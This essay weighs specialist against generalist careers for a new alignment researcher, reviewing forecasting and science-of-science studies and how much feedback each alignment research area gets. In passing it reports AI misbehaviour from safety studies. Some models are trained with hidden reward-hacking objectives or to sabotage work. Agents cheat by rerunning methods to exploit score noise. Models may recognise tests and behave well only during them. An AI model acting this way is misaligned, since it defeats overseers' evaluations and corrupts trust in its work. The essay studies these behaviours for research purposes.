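How to fix poor feedback depends on what is wrong with it. If outcomes are missing, people can look for them. The emergency doctor, for example, could phone patients a week after discharging them. If people's own actions distort the outcomes, they can vary those actions, so the waiter could give better service to some customers chosen at random. If neither is possible, people may be able to build a separate setting where someone knows the right answers.

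The psychologist Philip Tetlock took this last course with political forecasting. He had watched advisers on the left and the right explain away their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union. His talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007) described political forecasting as an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people keep their beliefs whatever happens. Forecasting tournaments are meant to change that. Participants give numerical forecasts on questions with a deadline, and the organizers score them. In an essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner described a tournament with five competing teams, funded by a branch of the US intelligence community. Tetlock's team planned to assign 2,400 volunteers to different approaches to the problems and compare the results.

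Such repairs have limits, because a tournament can score a forecast about next year, but a researcher may need to know which direction will matter in 20 years. If she practises on questions that resolve quickly, she may get better at those without getting better at the one she cares about. So breadth could still be useful for questions that can't be scored in a tournament.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and simple rules

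Tetlock's earlier study of political experts is the best evidence on Epstein's side. Over almost 20 years, he collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts, journalists and others. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, Collins explains that the experts typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. They had 12 years' experience on average but barely outperformed someone who gave each outcome an equal chance. They were no more accurate in their own specialities than outside them.

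Some experts did better than others, and the difference lay in how they thought. Tetlock called the two groups hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs applied one big idea to many subjects and were often certain of the answer. Foxes used many ideas, looked for information that conflicted with their views, and were less sure of themselves. Foxes were more accurate on both of Tetlock's measures. When events surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, while hedgehogs did so by only 19%. If a forecast should have dropped from 80% to 30%, a typical fox would have lowered it to about 50%, and a typical hedgehog to about 70%.

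The foxes were still not very accurate. Gardner and Tetlock report that they beat random guessing, which the hedgehogs did not, and that they sometimes beat a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Statistical models beat everyone, even though breadth should be especially useful in this environment. According to the book's figures, as quoted by Rolling Alpha, the best human forecasters could hardly explain more than 20% of the variability in outcomes, while the models explained 47% on average.

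Epstein included the foxes in his case in a 2019 article for *The Atlantic*. In the passage reproduced in New Savanna's *"Foxes" are better at predicting the future than "hedgehogs"* (2019), he describes them as scholars who "were not vested in a single discipline" and reports that their advantage was greatest on long-term predictions. This is close to the evidence required for premise 2, because feedback on long-term predictions arrives later.

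But a person can be a fox without having a broad career. Gardner and Tetlock found that the two groups differed in style of thinking, not in qualifications. An economist who has studied only inflation could be a fox if she uses several models of inflation and trusts none of them completely. The graduate could try to think like a fox from her first week in interpretability. Perhaps working in several fields would make this easier, but Tetlock's comparison does not test that.

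According to Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs by arguing that they are good at conditional forecasts, such as how much the economy will grow if the government spends more. Researchers rely on conditional forecasts whenever they choose an experiment. Foxes can also be too open to possibilities. Tetlock asked experts to estimate the probabilities of many detailed scenarios for the break-up of Canada. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58 for all the experts and 2.09 for the foxes. Even after the totals were corrected, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

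### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues compared specialists directly with generalists. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also made forecasts about changes to national borders. The researchers could not score all the forecasts until 2022.

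They used the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

| | Specialists | Generalists | Always forecasting the average rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

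Specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons, but the small difference on borders could easily be due to chance. Feedback was equally late on both subjects, so delay alone doesn't determine whether deep knowledge is useful. The results probably differ because a weapons programme takes years and leaves signs that specialists can recognize, while borders depend more on wars and political crises that are hard to predict.

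The samples were very small. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and they made their estimates quickly. Tetlock and colleagues were surprised to find anything worth writing up. Still, these forecasts are a counterexample to the idea that slow feedback always favours generalists.

### Inventors, scientists and the burden of knowledge

Studies of creative work disagree about whether breadth helps. Teodoridis and colleagues review some in which breakthrough inventions often combined ideas from distant fields, and others in which specialized scientists and inventors were more productive and successful. One explanation they discuss is that unusual combinations produce a few great successes and many failures.

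More recent work is similarly divided. In *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026), generalist scientists were less attached to the literature from early in their careers and contributed to more disruptive teams. (Disruptive papers are ones that later researchers tend to cite instead of earlier work.) By contrast, the ETH Board's *The days of the generalist are gone. Long live the specialist!* describes a study of more than 30,000 biomedical researchers in which specialization gave a significant and lasting advantage in career impact. Both findings could be right, since disruptive work does not always lead to a successful career.

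Simple comparisons of generalists and specialists can also overstate the benefits of breadth. Someone who publishes 40 papers has more chances to publish in a second subfield than someone who publishes four. Productive researchers are therefore more likely to count as generalists, even if breadth didn't make them more productive.

In *The burden of knowledge and the 'death of the Renaissance man'* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that specialization tends to increase as knowledge accumulates, because newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. They can study longer, master a smaller part of the field, or work in teams with people who know the rest. Jones's framework can explain why doctorates have grown longer and collaboration has become more common.

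This burden depends on how much there is to learn, and it would exist even if feedback were perfect. Alignment is a young field, so the graduate could read much of the important work in one of its areas fairly quickly. But several areas also rely on machine learning, where there is far more to learn.

Better tools might reduce the burden. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) suggests that digital tools for finding and using knowledge could let small teams combine ideas without a specialist in every field. Nee and colleagues looked for this change in scientific papers published after 2022, when generative AI became widely available. They found no systematic departure from earlier trends, and no clear difference between subfields that had used AI heavily and those that hadn't. Their data end in 2025, so they can't show the effects of newer tools.

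### Mathematics after the Soviet collapse

Comparing fast-changing fields with slow ones is difficult because talented people may speed up the fields they join. Teodoridis and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the collapse of the Soviet system, which mathematicians elsewhere did not cause. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely in isolation and were further ahead in some subfields than in others. The collapse suddenly made their results available to outsiders. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

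The researchers followed 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000. They measured each person's breadth before the collapse as

breadth = 1 − √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₃₃²)

where each s is the share of her papers in one of 33 subfields. A mathematician with all her papers in one subfield scores 0 and counted as a specialist. One who divided her papers equally between two subfields scores 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.29, which is about where the cutoff for generalists lay.

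They then compared how each group's output changed after 1989, counting each paper as one plus the citations it later received. In the less affected subfields, specialists fell 22% behind generalists. In the most affected subfields, specialists' relative position was 83% better than in the less affected ones, so they gained about 43% on generalists (0.78 × 1.83 ≈ 1.43). The table combines the study's estimates, with generalists in the less affected subfields set at 100.

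| Output after 1989, adjusted for earlier output | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Less affected subfields | 100 | 78 |
| Most affected subfields | 63 | 90 |

Teodoridis and colleagues think specialists could absorb the new results faster and see which gaps those results filled, while generalists struggled to keep up with several subfields at once. In slower subfields, specialists were running out of new combinations of familiar ideas, and generalists could borrow ideas from elsewhere. Competition probably widened the gap between the two groups, because specialists also became more popular as collaborators in the fast subfields. Job competition from Soviet emigrants does not seem to explain the result, since it also held in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians.

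This is stronger evidence than most comparisons of careers, because the shock came from outside and the study covers the same people before and after it. But its generalists were still fairly narrow. In an interview transcribed in SubEasy's *David Epstein*, Epstein describes a generalist as someone who at some point gives up depth to broaden her toolbox. He probably doesn't mean a mathematician who works on two kinds of algebra. The study also concerns established researchers, so it can't show how someone should start a career.

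### The cost of moving to a new field

Researchers who move away from their earlier work tend to have less impact. Ryan Hill and colleagues analysed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015 for *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They found this "pivot penalty" across fields and career stages, and it has grown over time, according to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*. In an editorial on the study, *Nature* argued that institutions should reward people for exploring new fields, presumably because science as a whole can benefit from moves that reduce a researcher's own impact.

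The pivot penalty measures how people receive the work after a move, and it may miss later benefits. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review, objects that the study did not explore the benefits of pivoting enough and that the timing of rewards might explain some of the result. Researchers may also move because their earlier work was going badly, in which case they might have had less impact wherever they went.

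The graduate has little earlier work to move away from, but that may not protect her. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a similar penalty among applicants for PhD programmes in a new discipline. The penalty was roughly three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who published in that discipline, although the evidence for this is only suggestive. Students who changed discipline were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

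These results are evidence against the hope that early moves lead to brilliant careers for a few people. They are less relevant to someone moving from interpretability to evaluations, which is a much smaller change than switching disciplines. If the graduate wants to make a bigger move, working with somebody in the new area first could help her enter it.

### Slow feedback and fast change

Poor feedback and changing rules cause different problems, although popular accounts of wicked environments often combine them. When feedback is poor, people can't tell whether they are right. What they learn may also be correct at the time but wrong by the time they use it, if the rules change fast.

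| | Slower change | Faster change |
|---|---|---|
| Good feedback | Generalists gained on specialists in mathematics | Specialists gained on generalists in mathematics |
| Late feedback | Specialists forecast better on nuclear weapons, but not on borders | No direct comparison |

Mathematicians can check each other's proofs however fast their subfield is changing, so the Soviet study isolates the effect of faster change fairly well. Its result favours depth. Nuclear weapons and borders change slowly, and feedback on forecasts about them takes decades. Depth helped with forecasts on one of these subjects and made no difference on the other. Neither result is what premise 2 would predict.

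The kind of change matters too. The Soviet results added to what mathematicians knew, and a theorem proved in 1975 was still true in 1995. In alignment research, a new kind of model may make an old technique useless. Someone who has spent five years on that technique could find much of her expertise obsolete, and a generalist might recover faster. The mathematicians' experience is therefore weak evidence about alignment research.

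Slow feedback and fast change are worst together. Suppose an alignment project takes three years to show whether it was a good idea, and the models change substantially every year. By the time the researcher gets her answer, it will be about models that nobody uses. Running five such projects in different areas wouldn't solve this, because all five would have the same problem. It would help more to find an early test of each idea, or to learn skills that stay useful across models, such as designing controlled experiments.

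### Breadth across a team

A team can be broad even if each of its members is narrow. Collins describes an example from Tetlock's data. Individual hedgehogs were less accurate than foxes, but the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes.

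Averages help because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose one hedgehog gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 10%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.81, an average of 0.41. Their average forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A fox who considered both their arguments and settled on 50% would have scored the same. Averaging works only when people make different mistakes. Tetlock's hedgehogs held a wide range of political views, but ten researchers from the same laboratory might all be wrong in the same direction.

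Science seems to be getting more of its breadth from teams. Nee and colleagues found that as teams grew and papers became narrower, the range of work the papers cited stayed the same or widened slightly. They also tested whether depth raised citations more for researchers with broad backgrounds. There is no sign that it did, since the estimated extra effect was 0.7%, with a 95% interval from −4.9% to 6.6%.

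Teams do not become broad automatically. *The Longevity of Innovation* found that generalists tended to work with other generalists and specialists with other specialists. Somebody also has to understand enough of each field to connect them, because two experimental designs can't be averaged the way forecasts can. On a team that already includes a theorist, an engineer and someone who knows policy, the graduate could specialize and ask her colleagues about the rest. If she works alone, she will need more breadth.

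### A narrower version of premise 2

Given this evidence, premise 2 should be about methods and sources of advice, not careers. When feedback is poor, people should first try to improve it or use a tested model. If they can do neither, they should compare several independent perspectives on the problem, whether they learn these themselves or get them from colleagues. When knowledge in a field is growing quickly, depth is likely to become more valuable.

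This version does not support the claim that wicked feedback is a reason to sample several research areas. The graduate may still have good reasons to sample, such as finding out which work suits her. But if she is worried about feedback, she should compare the areas by how often she would learn that she was wrong, and spending a year in each is a slow way to find that out.

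## How fast and how true the feedback is in each area of alignment research

Premise 3 of the argument about careers is that alignment research is a wicked learning environment. Even if Karnofsky is right that progress towards the field's ultimate goal is hard to measure, researchers get daily feedback on their code, experiments and proofs. The quality of that feedback varies a lot between areas.

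### Three questions and five measures

Suppose the graduate builds a tool to detect when a model is lying. She can test at once whether her code works. To find out whether the tool detects lies, she needs examples that she knows are lies, which may take weeks to collect. She may wait years to learn whether it works on much more capable systems, whose lies may look different.

Five measures help to compare the feedback on these questions:

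- Delay is the time between doing something and seeing the result.
- Noise is how much a result changes when she repeats the same test.
- Ground truth is either available to check her results against or missing.
- Match is how closely the models and behaviour she studies resemble the future systems that worry her.
- Stability is how long a lesson stays true as models change.

Of these, only a poor match and unpredictable change make an environment wicked by Hogarth's 2015 definition. A lack of ground truth makes a poor match harder to notice.

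### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Interpretability researchers can often run an experiment on a small model in minutes, but they worked for years on a tool called a sparse autoencoder before learning how it compared with much simpler methods on practical tasks.

A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, its activations, written x. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite x as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands of candidates:

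z = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here z gives the strength of each feature, σ sets most of these strengths to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights W and b to make the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping few features active. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. After training, they look at which texts activate each one and may find, for example, a feature for question marks.

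To train a linear probe, a researcher needs labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. She fits a weight for each number in the model's activation vector x so that the weighted sum w·x + b is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The probe detects only what she trained it to detect and doesn't explain how the model works.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, compared the two methods in a post on the Alignment Forum. They trained detectors of harmful intent on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of the test prompts included new "jailbreaks", text that people add to get past a model's refusals. The team expected detectors based on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because they would be less able to fit accidental patterns.

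Instead, the linear probe gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time, even on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors based on a few autoencoder features were almost perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones. The team decided to explore other research directions, citing this result, other groups' negative results and known flaws in autoencoders.

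Researchers had often judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. This measure is fast and precise, but another group of researchers warns in the post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that it may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. The group repeatedly believed promising results that disappeared when it tried harder to find a good simple method for comparison. In the accompanying paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could also match some of autoencoders' apparent successes.

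Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder's results against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and found that they recovered only 9% of those features.

Better proxies are hard to build. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from the standard test suite. In one of them, researchers remove the features most relevant to one category, such as a profession, and check that the model's representations of other categories survive. Chanin ran this test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. At one common setting, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021. To be 95% confident that two single scores really differ, a researcher would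 need a gap of about

2.78 × √2 × 0.021 ≈ 0.08

which is nearly as large as the score itself. At another setting, the scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. No measure distinguished between autoencoders as clearly as reconstruction error did. So the field's most precise feedback came from a measure that could improve without making the tool more useful.

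Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, questioned how much the DeepMind result shows about autoencoders, arguing that even a perfect one might not produce detectors that work better on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues concede that they are now less sure what a perfect autoencoder should have achieved. Their autoencoders did help them notice that only the harmless prompts in an early dataset contained questions.

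Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that autoencoders can outperform simple methods at steering a model's behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that positive and negative results can both be right because studies use different set-ups and comparisons. Interpretability researchers can therefore find out within days whether a tool beats a strong, simple alternative on a particular task if they have labelled examples, but they still have to decide which tasks matter.

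### What benchmark scores leave out

People who work on evaluations also get quick results, often by running a model on a fixed set of prompts, called a benchmark. They may also have ground truth, because many benchmark questions have known answers. It is harder to tell from a score how the model will behave outside the test.

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known risks, while just two looked for unforeseen ones. Researchers who test only for known failures get no data on the others, just as the personnel manager gets no data on how low scorers would have performed.

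In addition, 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which ignore how bad each failure is and how often the situation arises. For example, two chatbots would get the same benchmark score if each gave a dangerous answer to 2% of dangerous requests. But if one got 1,000 dangerous requests per million and the other got 100, the first would give 20 dangerous answers per million requests and the second would give two.

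Benchmarks also go out of date. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* notes that even difficult capability tests quickly become too easy. A more serious worry for safety tests is that a capable model may recognize a test and behave well only until it is over. An evaluator would then see better scores and wrongly conclude that the model had become safer.

### Looking for planted flaws

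In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, so that an auditing exercise would have a known correct answer. The objective was to get high scores from a reward model, the kind of automated judge that developers use in training, including by exploiting the judge's errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

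The teams' methods included inspecting sparse autoencoder features, but Marks, who worked on the exercise, later said that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well. This made the success weaker evidence for autoencoders. Such a search would be hard to use on a flaw that left no obvious trace in the training data.

The exercise gave the teams clear answers, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Teams also can't play again once they know the objective. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replaced the human teams. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents solved it 42% of the time. Because researchers can restart an agent as often as they like, they can measure whether a tool helps. However, Anthropic had used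 this game while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on other games.

A bigger uncertainty is whether planted flaws resemble those that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to a country, using four training recipes for each. On the easiest recipe, an AI investigator found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs, averaged across tools. On the hardest, it succeeded in 22.2%, and it did worse with most tools than by just chatting with the model. A researcher who tested a tool only on the easiest recipe might have concluded that it worked.

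Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found large differences in how easily their tools detected a planted behaviour, even between models that showed it about equally often. When they mixed the behaviour into a model's original training, which is closer to how natural flaws arise, it was often harder to detect. This suggests that tests on planted flaws make the tools look better than they are.

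But *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found a case where planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. Planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities, and one common tool worked better on models that had kept more of those abilities. If some planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones and others are harder, researchers can't predict their success rate on natural flaws by simply lowering their rate on planted ones.

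Developers have also tested the audits they run before releasing a model. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). Using transcripts from an automated agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts.

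The researchers learned from this feedback that a person needs to read the worst transcripts. But they had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the audit provides little evidence about a model that hides.

### Ten failures that researchers can score

Researchers get the best feedback on whether a finding is true when they study failures they already know how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents had reduced ten such failures in small models with two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and making claims that a source does not support.

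For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model, saw its scores and tried again. It could also see the other agents' results. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.9 would therefore get 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the test questions.

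For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on another benchmark the agents did not know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

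The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents typically needed 6.4 hours of trial and error to overtake them. The comparison therefore reflects the value of feedback at least as much as who had better ideas, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest.

Trying many methods also makes noise a bigger problem. The best result came from about 150 attempts per failure, so luck probably inflated it. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had exploited this noise by rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score. The hidden benchmark protects against much of this, because a lucky score on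 the visible tests doesn't make a method more likely to do well on a new one.

Noise can also hide harm. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but their check could detect only drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, each time by too little to fail the check. If the changes had been random, the chance of ten drops out of ten would have been about 1 in 1,000, or somewhat higher because the tests shared the same prompts and some of the same models. The methods seem to have weakened this ability by amounts that no single test was precise enough to show.

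In a further experiment, closer to current systems, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved model scored 65% on alignment in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released version. This is some evidence that a weaker system can help align a stronger one, though the two were close in ability.

Chen and colleagues say the results may not extend to research that is hard to score. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Some failures may appear only after days of autonomous work, which would make each attempt much slower, and no benchmark exists for failures that nobody has discovered.

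### Overseeing work that people cannot easily check

Research on scalable oversight deals with tasks that lack ground truth by definition. In its list of research directions, Anthropic says that human feedback on such tasks may be noisy because experts disagree, may contain systematic mistakes, and is scarce because experts' time is expensive.

Systematic grading mistakes are the most misleading. Suppose people grade a model's answers to 100 questions, and on 10 of them they prefer a plausible wrong answer to the right one. A model that answers every question correctly will score 90, while a model that has learned the graders' mistakes will score 100 with only 90 correct answers. A researcher who trusts the grades will think the second model is better, and grading more questions of the same kind would make her more confident in that wrong conclusion.

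Researchers can study this problem using questions whose answers they know but withhold. In weak-to-strong generalization, they train a capable model on labels from a weaker one, such as GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2, then score the capable model against the correct answers. If it does better than the weaker model, it has not just copied that model's mistakes. In another approach, researchers hide some of the relevant information from the person judging the work.

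Once researchers have the correct answers, they can run experiments on oversight as quickly as experiments on the ten failures. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one.

But the correct answers come from tasks that people can already solve. The concern, as in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), is AI smarter than people, which GPT-4 was not. A person judging a superhuman system's research may not know what she is missing, unlike a judge who knows she can't see part of a text.

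In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, the UK government's AI Security Institute asks for test problems that are realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems and that don't get easier as models become more capable. The institute knew of no earlier work on this. For now, oversight researchers can learn whether a method works on their substitute problems, but not how well those problems represent the real ones.

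### Theory and proof checkers

Theorists can get some of the most reliable feedback in the field. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from its assumptions. The check is usually quick and has almost no noise, and the theorem will still be true when new models come out.

A proof checker doesn't test whether a theorem matters for real systems. Suppose a theorist defines a system as safe if it never gives an answer from a list of forbidden ones, and proves that her design meets this definition. A system that never answers anything would also meet it. The checker will accept her proof even if the definition leaves out something important.

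Real systems may also fail to meet a theorem's assumptions. For example, a theorem about debate between two AI systems might state that the honest system always wins if it can find the error in the other's argument. Suppose the dishonest system presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the human judge has time to check only one step. The honest system can win by pointing to the wrong step if it knows which one it is, but if it has to guess, it has one chance in 1,000. The theorem would still be true in that case, but it wouldn't be useful because its assumption isn't met.

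This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. UK AISI wants researchers to collect questions on which a dishonest system could use such arguments successfully. Theorists could then test the assumption on real models and get feedback on its relevance as well as on their proofs. As with other experiments, the results might not hold for later models, which might be better at finding errors or at hiding them.

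### Governance

People who work on governance can rarely test their work the way programmers can by running code. The closest test is whether a reader understands a memo, which the graduate could find out in a day. She might learn within months whether officials adopted her proposal, but adoption is a proxy for the proposal's quality, because officials may adopt a bad policy for political reasons or reject a good one.

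Suppose her proposal is a law requiring companies to report AI accidents. In the year after it takes effect, reported accidents double. The law may have failed, or companies may now be reporting accidents they used to keep quiet about. AI systems may also have become more common that year. She can't observe the same country without the law, and comparing it with other countries will help only if they are similar in other ways.

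Her best evidence may be about smaller questions, such as whether companies understand the form and submit it on time. She could improve it by asking for independent inspections before and after the law takes effect, instead of relying on companies' reports. But a law written for today's chatbots may not suit systems that act on their own for weeks. And if a law is meant to prevent a rare disaster, years without such a disaster are weak evidence that it works.

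### Where premise 3 holds

Most areas of alignment research are kind environments for learning whether code works or a proof is valid. The quality of feedback on whether a finding is true depends more on the method than on the area. For example, an interpretability researcher who tests her tool on labelled examples and compares it with a strong alternative gets much better feedback than a colleague who looks only at reconstruction error.

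Most areas are wicked environments for learning whether the work will help with more capable systems. Researchers can't yet test the systems they are worried about, and those systems may differ from today's in ways that matter. Tests on somewhat larger models help, but they extend the evidence only a little. Premise 3 is therefore true of this question, which is the field's most important, but false of much of the field's daily work.

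The graduate risks trusting her judgment about the distant future because her judgment about daily work is good, as Kahneman and Klein's financial analyst did. Moving between areas would not remove this risk, because none of them gives direct feedback on future systems.

The table rates the feedback researchers get about whether a finding is true and about how far it is likely to apply to future systems. The ratings are rough, and the feedback on individual projects can be much better or worse.

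| Area | Delay | Noise | Ground truth | Match with future systems | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Minutes to weeks | Low for reconstruction error, high for some benchmarks | Only for labelled tasks, artificial data and planted flaws | Uncertain | Findings may not carry over to new models |
| Evaluations of known failures | Minutes to days | Moderate, and enough to hide small costs | Often good | Weak if models recognize tests | Low, as benchmarks become too easy |
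| Planted flaws | Hours to days | High with a few human teams, lower with many AI runs | Good | Unknown, and results vary with the training recipe | Uncertain |
| Oversight | Hours to weeks | Moderate | Good on substitute problems, missing on real ones | Weak for tasks beyond human ability | Low, as models overtake their judges |
| Theory | Minutes once a proof is in formal language | Almost none | Good for theorems, missing for their relevance | Depends on the assumptions | High for theorems, uncertain for their relevance |
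| Governance | Months to decades | Very high | Rare | Weak for laws written around current systems | Low |

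## Whether researchers can learn to judge research ideas

Research taste is the skill alignment employers find hardest to hire for, and researchers get very little feedback on it. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, people could fail to develop it for two reasons. There may be no reliable signs in advance of which ideas will work, or such signs may exist but researchers get too few chances to learn them.

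### Fast skills and slow skills

Nanda, who has mentored dozens of newcomers to interpretability, sorts research skills by how soon people find out how well they did.

| Time to feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the area's main concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
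| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to abandon a direction; spotting a bad idea without trying it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

He recommends learning the fast skills first. In the meantime, a newcomer can get ideas from a mentor or extend a published paper. Some skills have both fast and slow parts. A researcher sees her graph as soon as the experiment ends, but she may take much longer to discover that it doesn't support her conclusion.

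Nanda uses "taste" to mean judgment in any open-ended research decision, such as whether a strange result is worth pursuing. He thinks taste is mostly learned but often transfers poorly from other fields. If he is right, the graduate would have to relearn some of it after a big change of field. He also warns that beginners tend to feel sure of their ideas well before they can tell good ones from bad.

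In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah uses "research taste" more narrowly, to mean the ability to choose good problems. He thinks this is hard to learn because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher finds out only a few times a year whether she chose well.

A few results a year are weak evidence of how well a researcher picks ideas. Suppose two researchers each finish three projects a year. One picks ideas that work 60% of the time, and the other picks ideas that work 40% of the time. After five years they have 15 results each, and there is about an 18% chance that the second researcher has had at least as many successes as the first.

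### How far researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. It compares their judgments with those of safety researchers, so it also measures how much the researchers agree with each other.

Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals, using questions mostly based on real proposals from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. Four of them read each proposal, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To see whether a researcher's preference between two proposals was widely shared, Baig and colleagues compared it with the scores from the other pair, who had not joined that researcher's discussion.

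Researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% of the time afterwards. Random choices would have agreed about 50% of the time. Agreement rose only for preferences held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and these made up less than a fifth of the total.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with these clear preferences 77% of the time. But if the graduate asks two researchers to choose between her two best ideas, and neither has a strong view, she shouldn't expect them to agree much more often than chance.

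The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers could talk to a colleague before settling on their scores. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, which the researchers had been told not to do.

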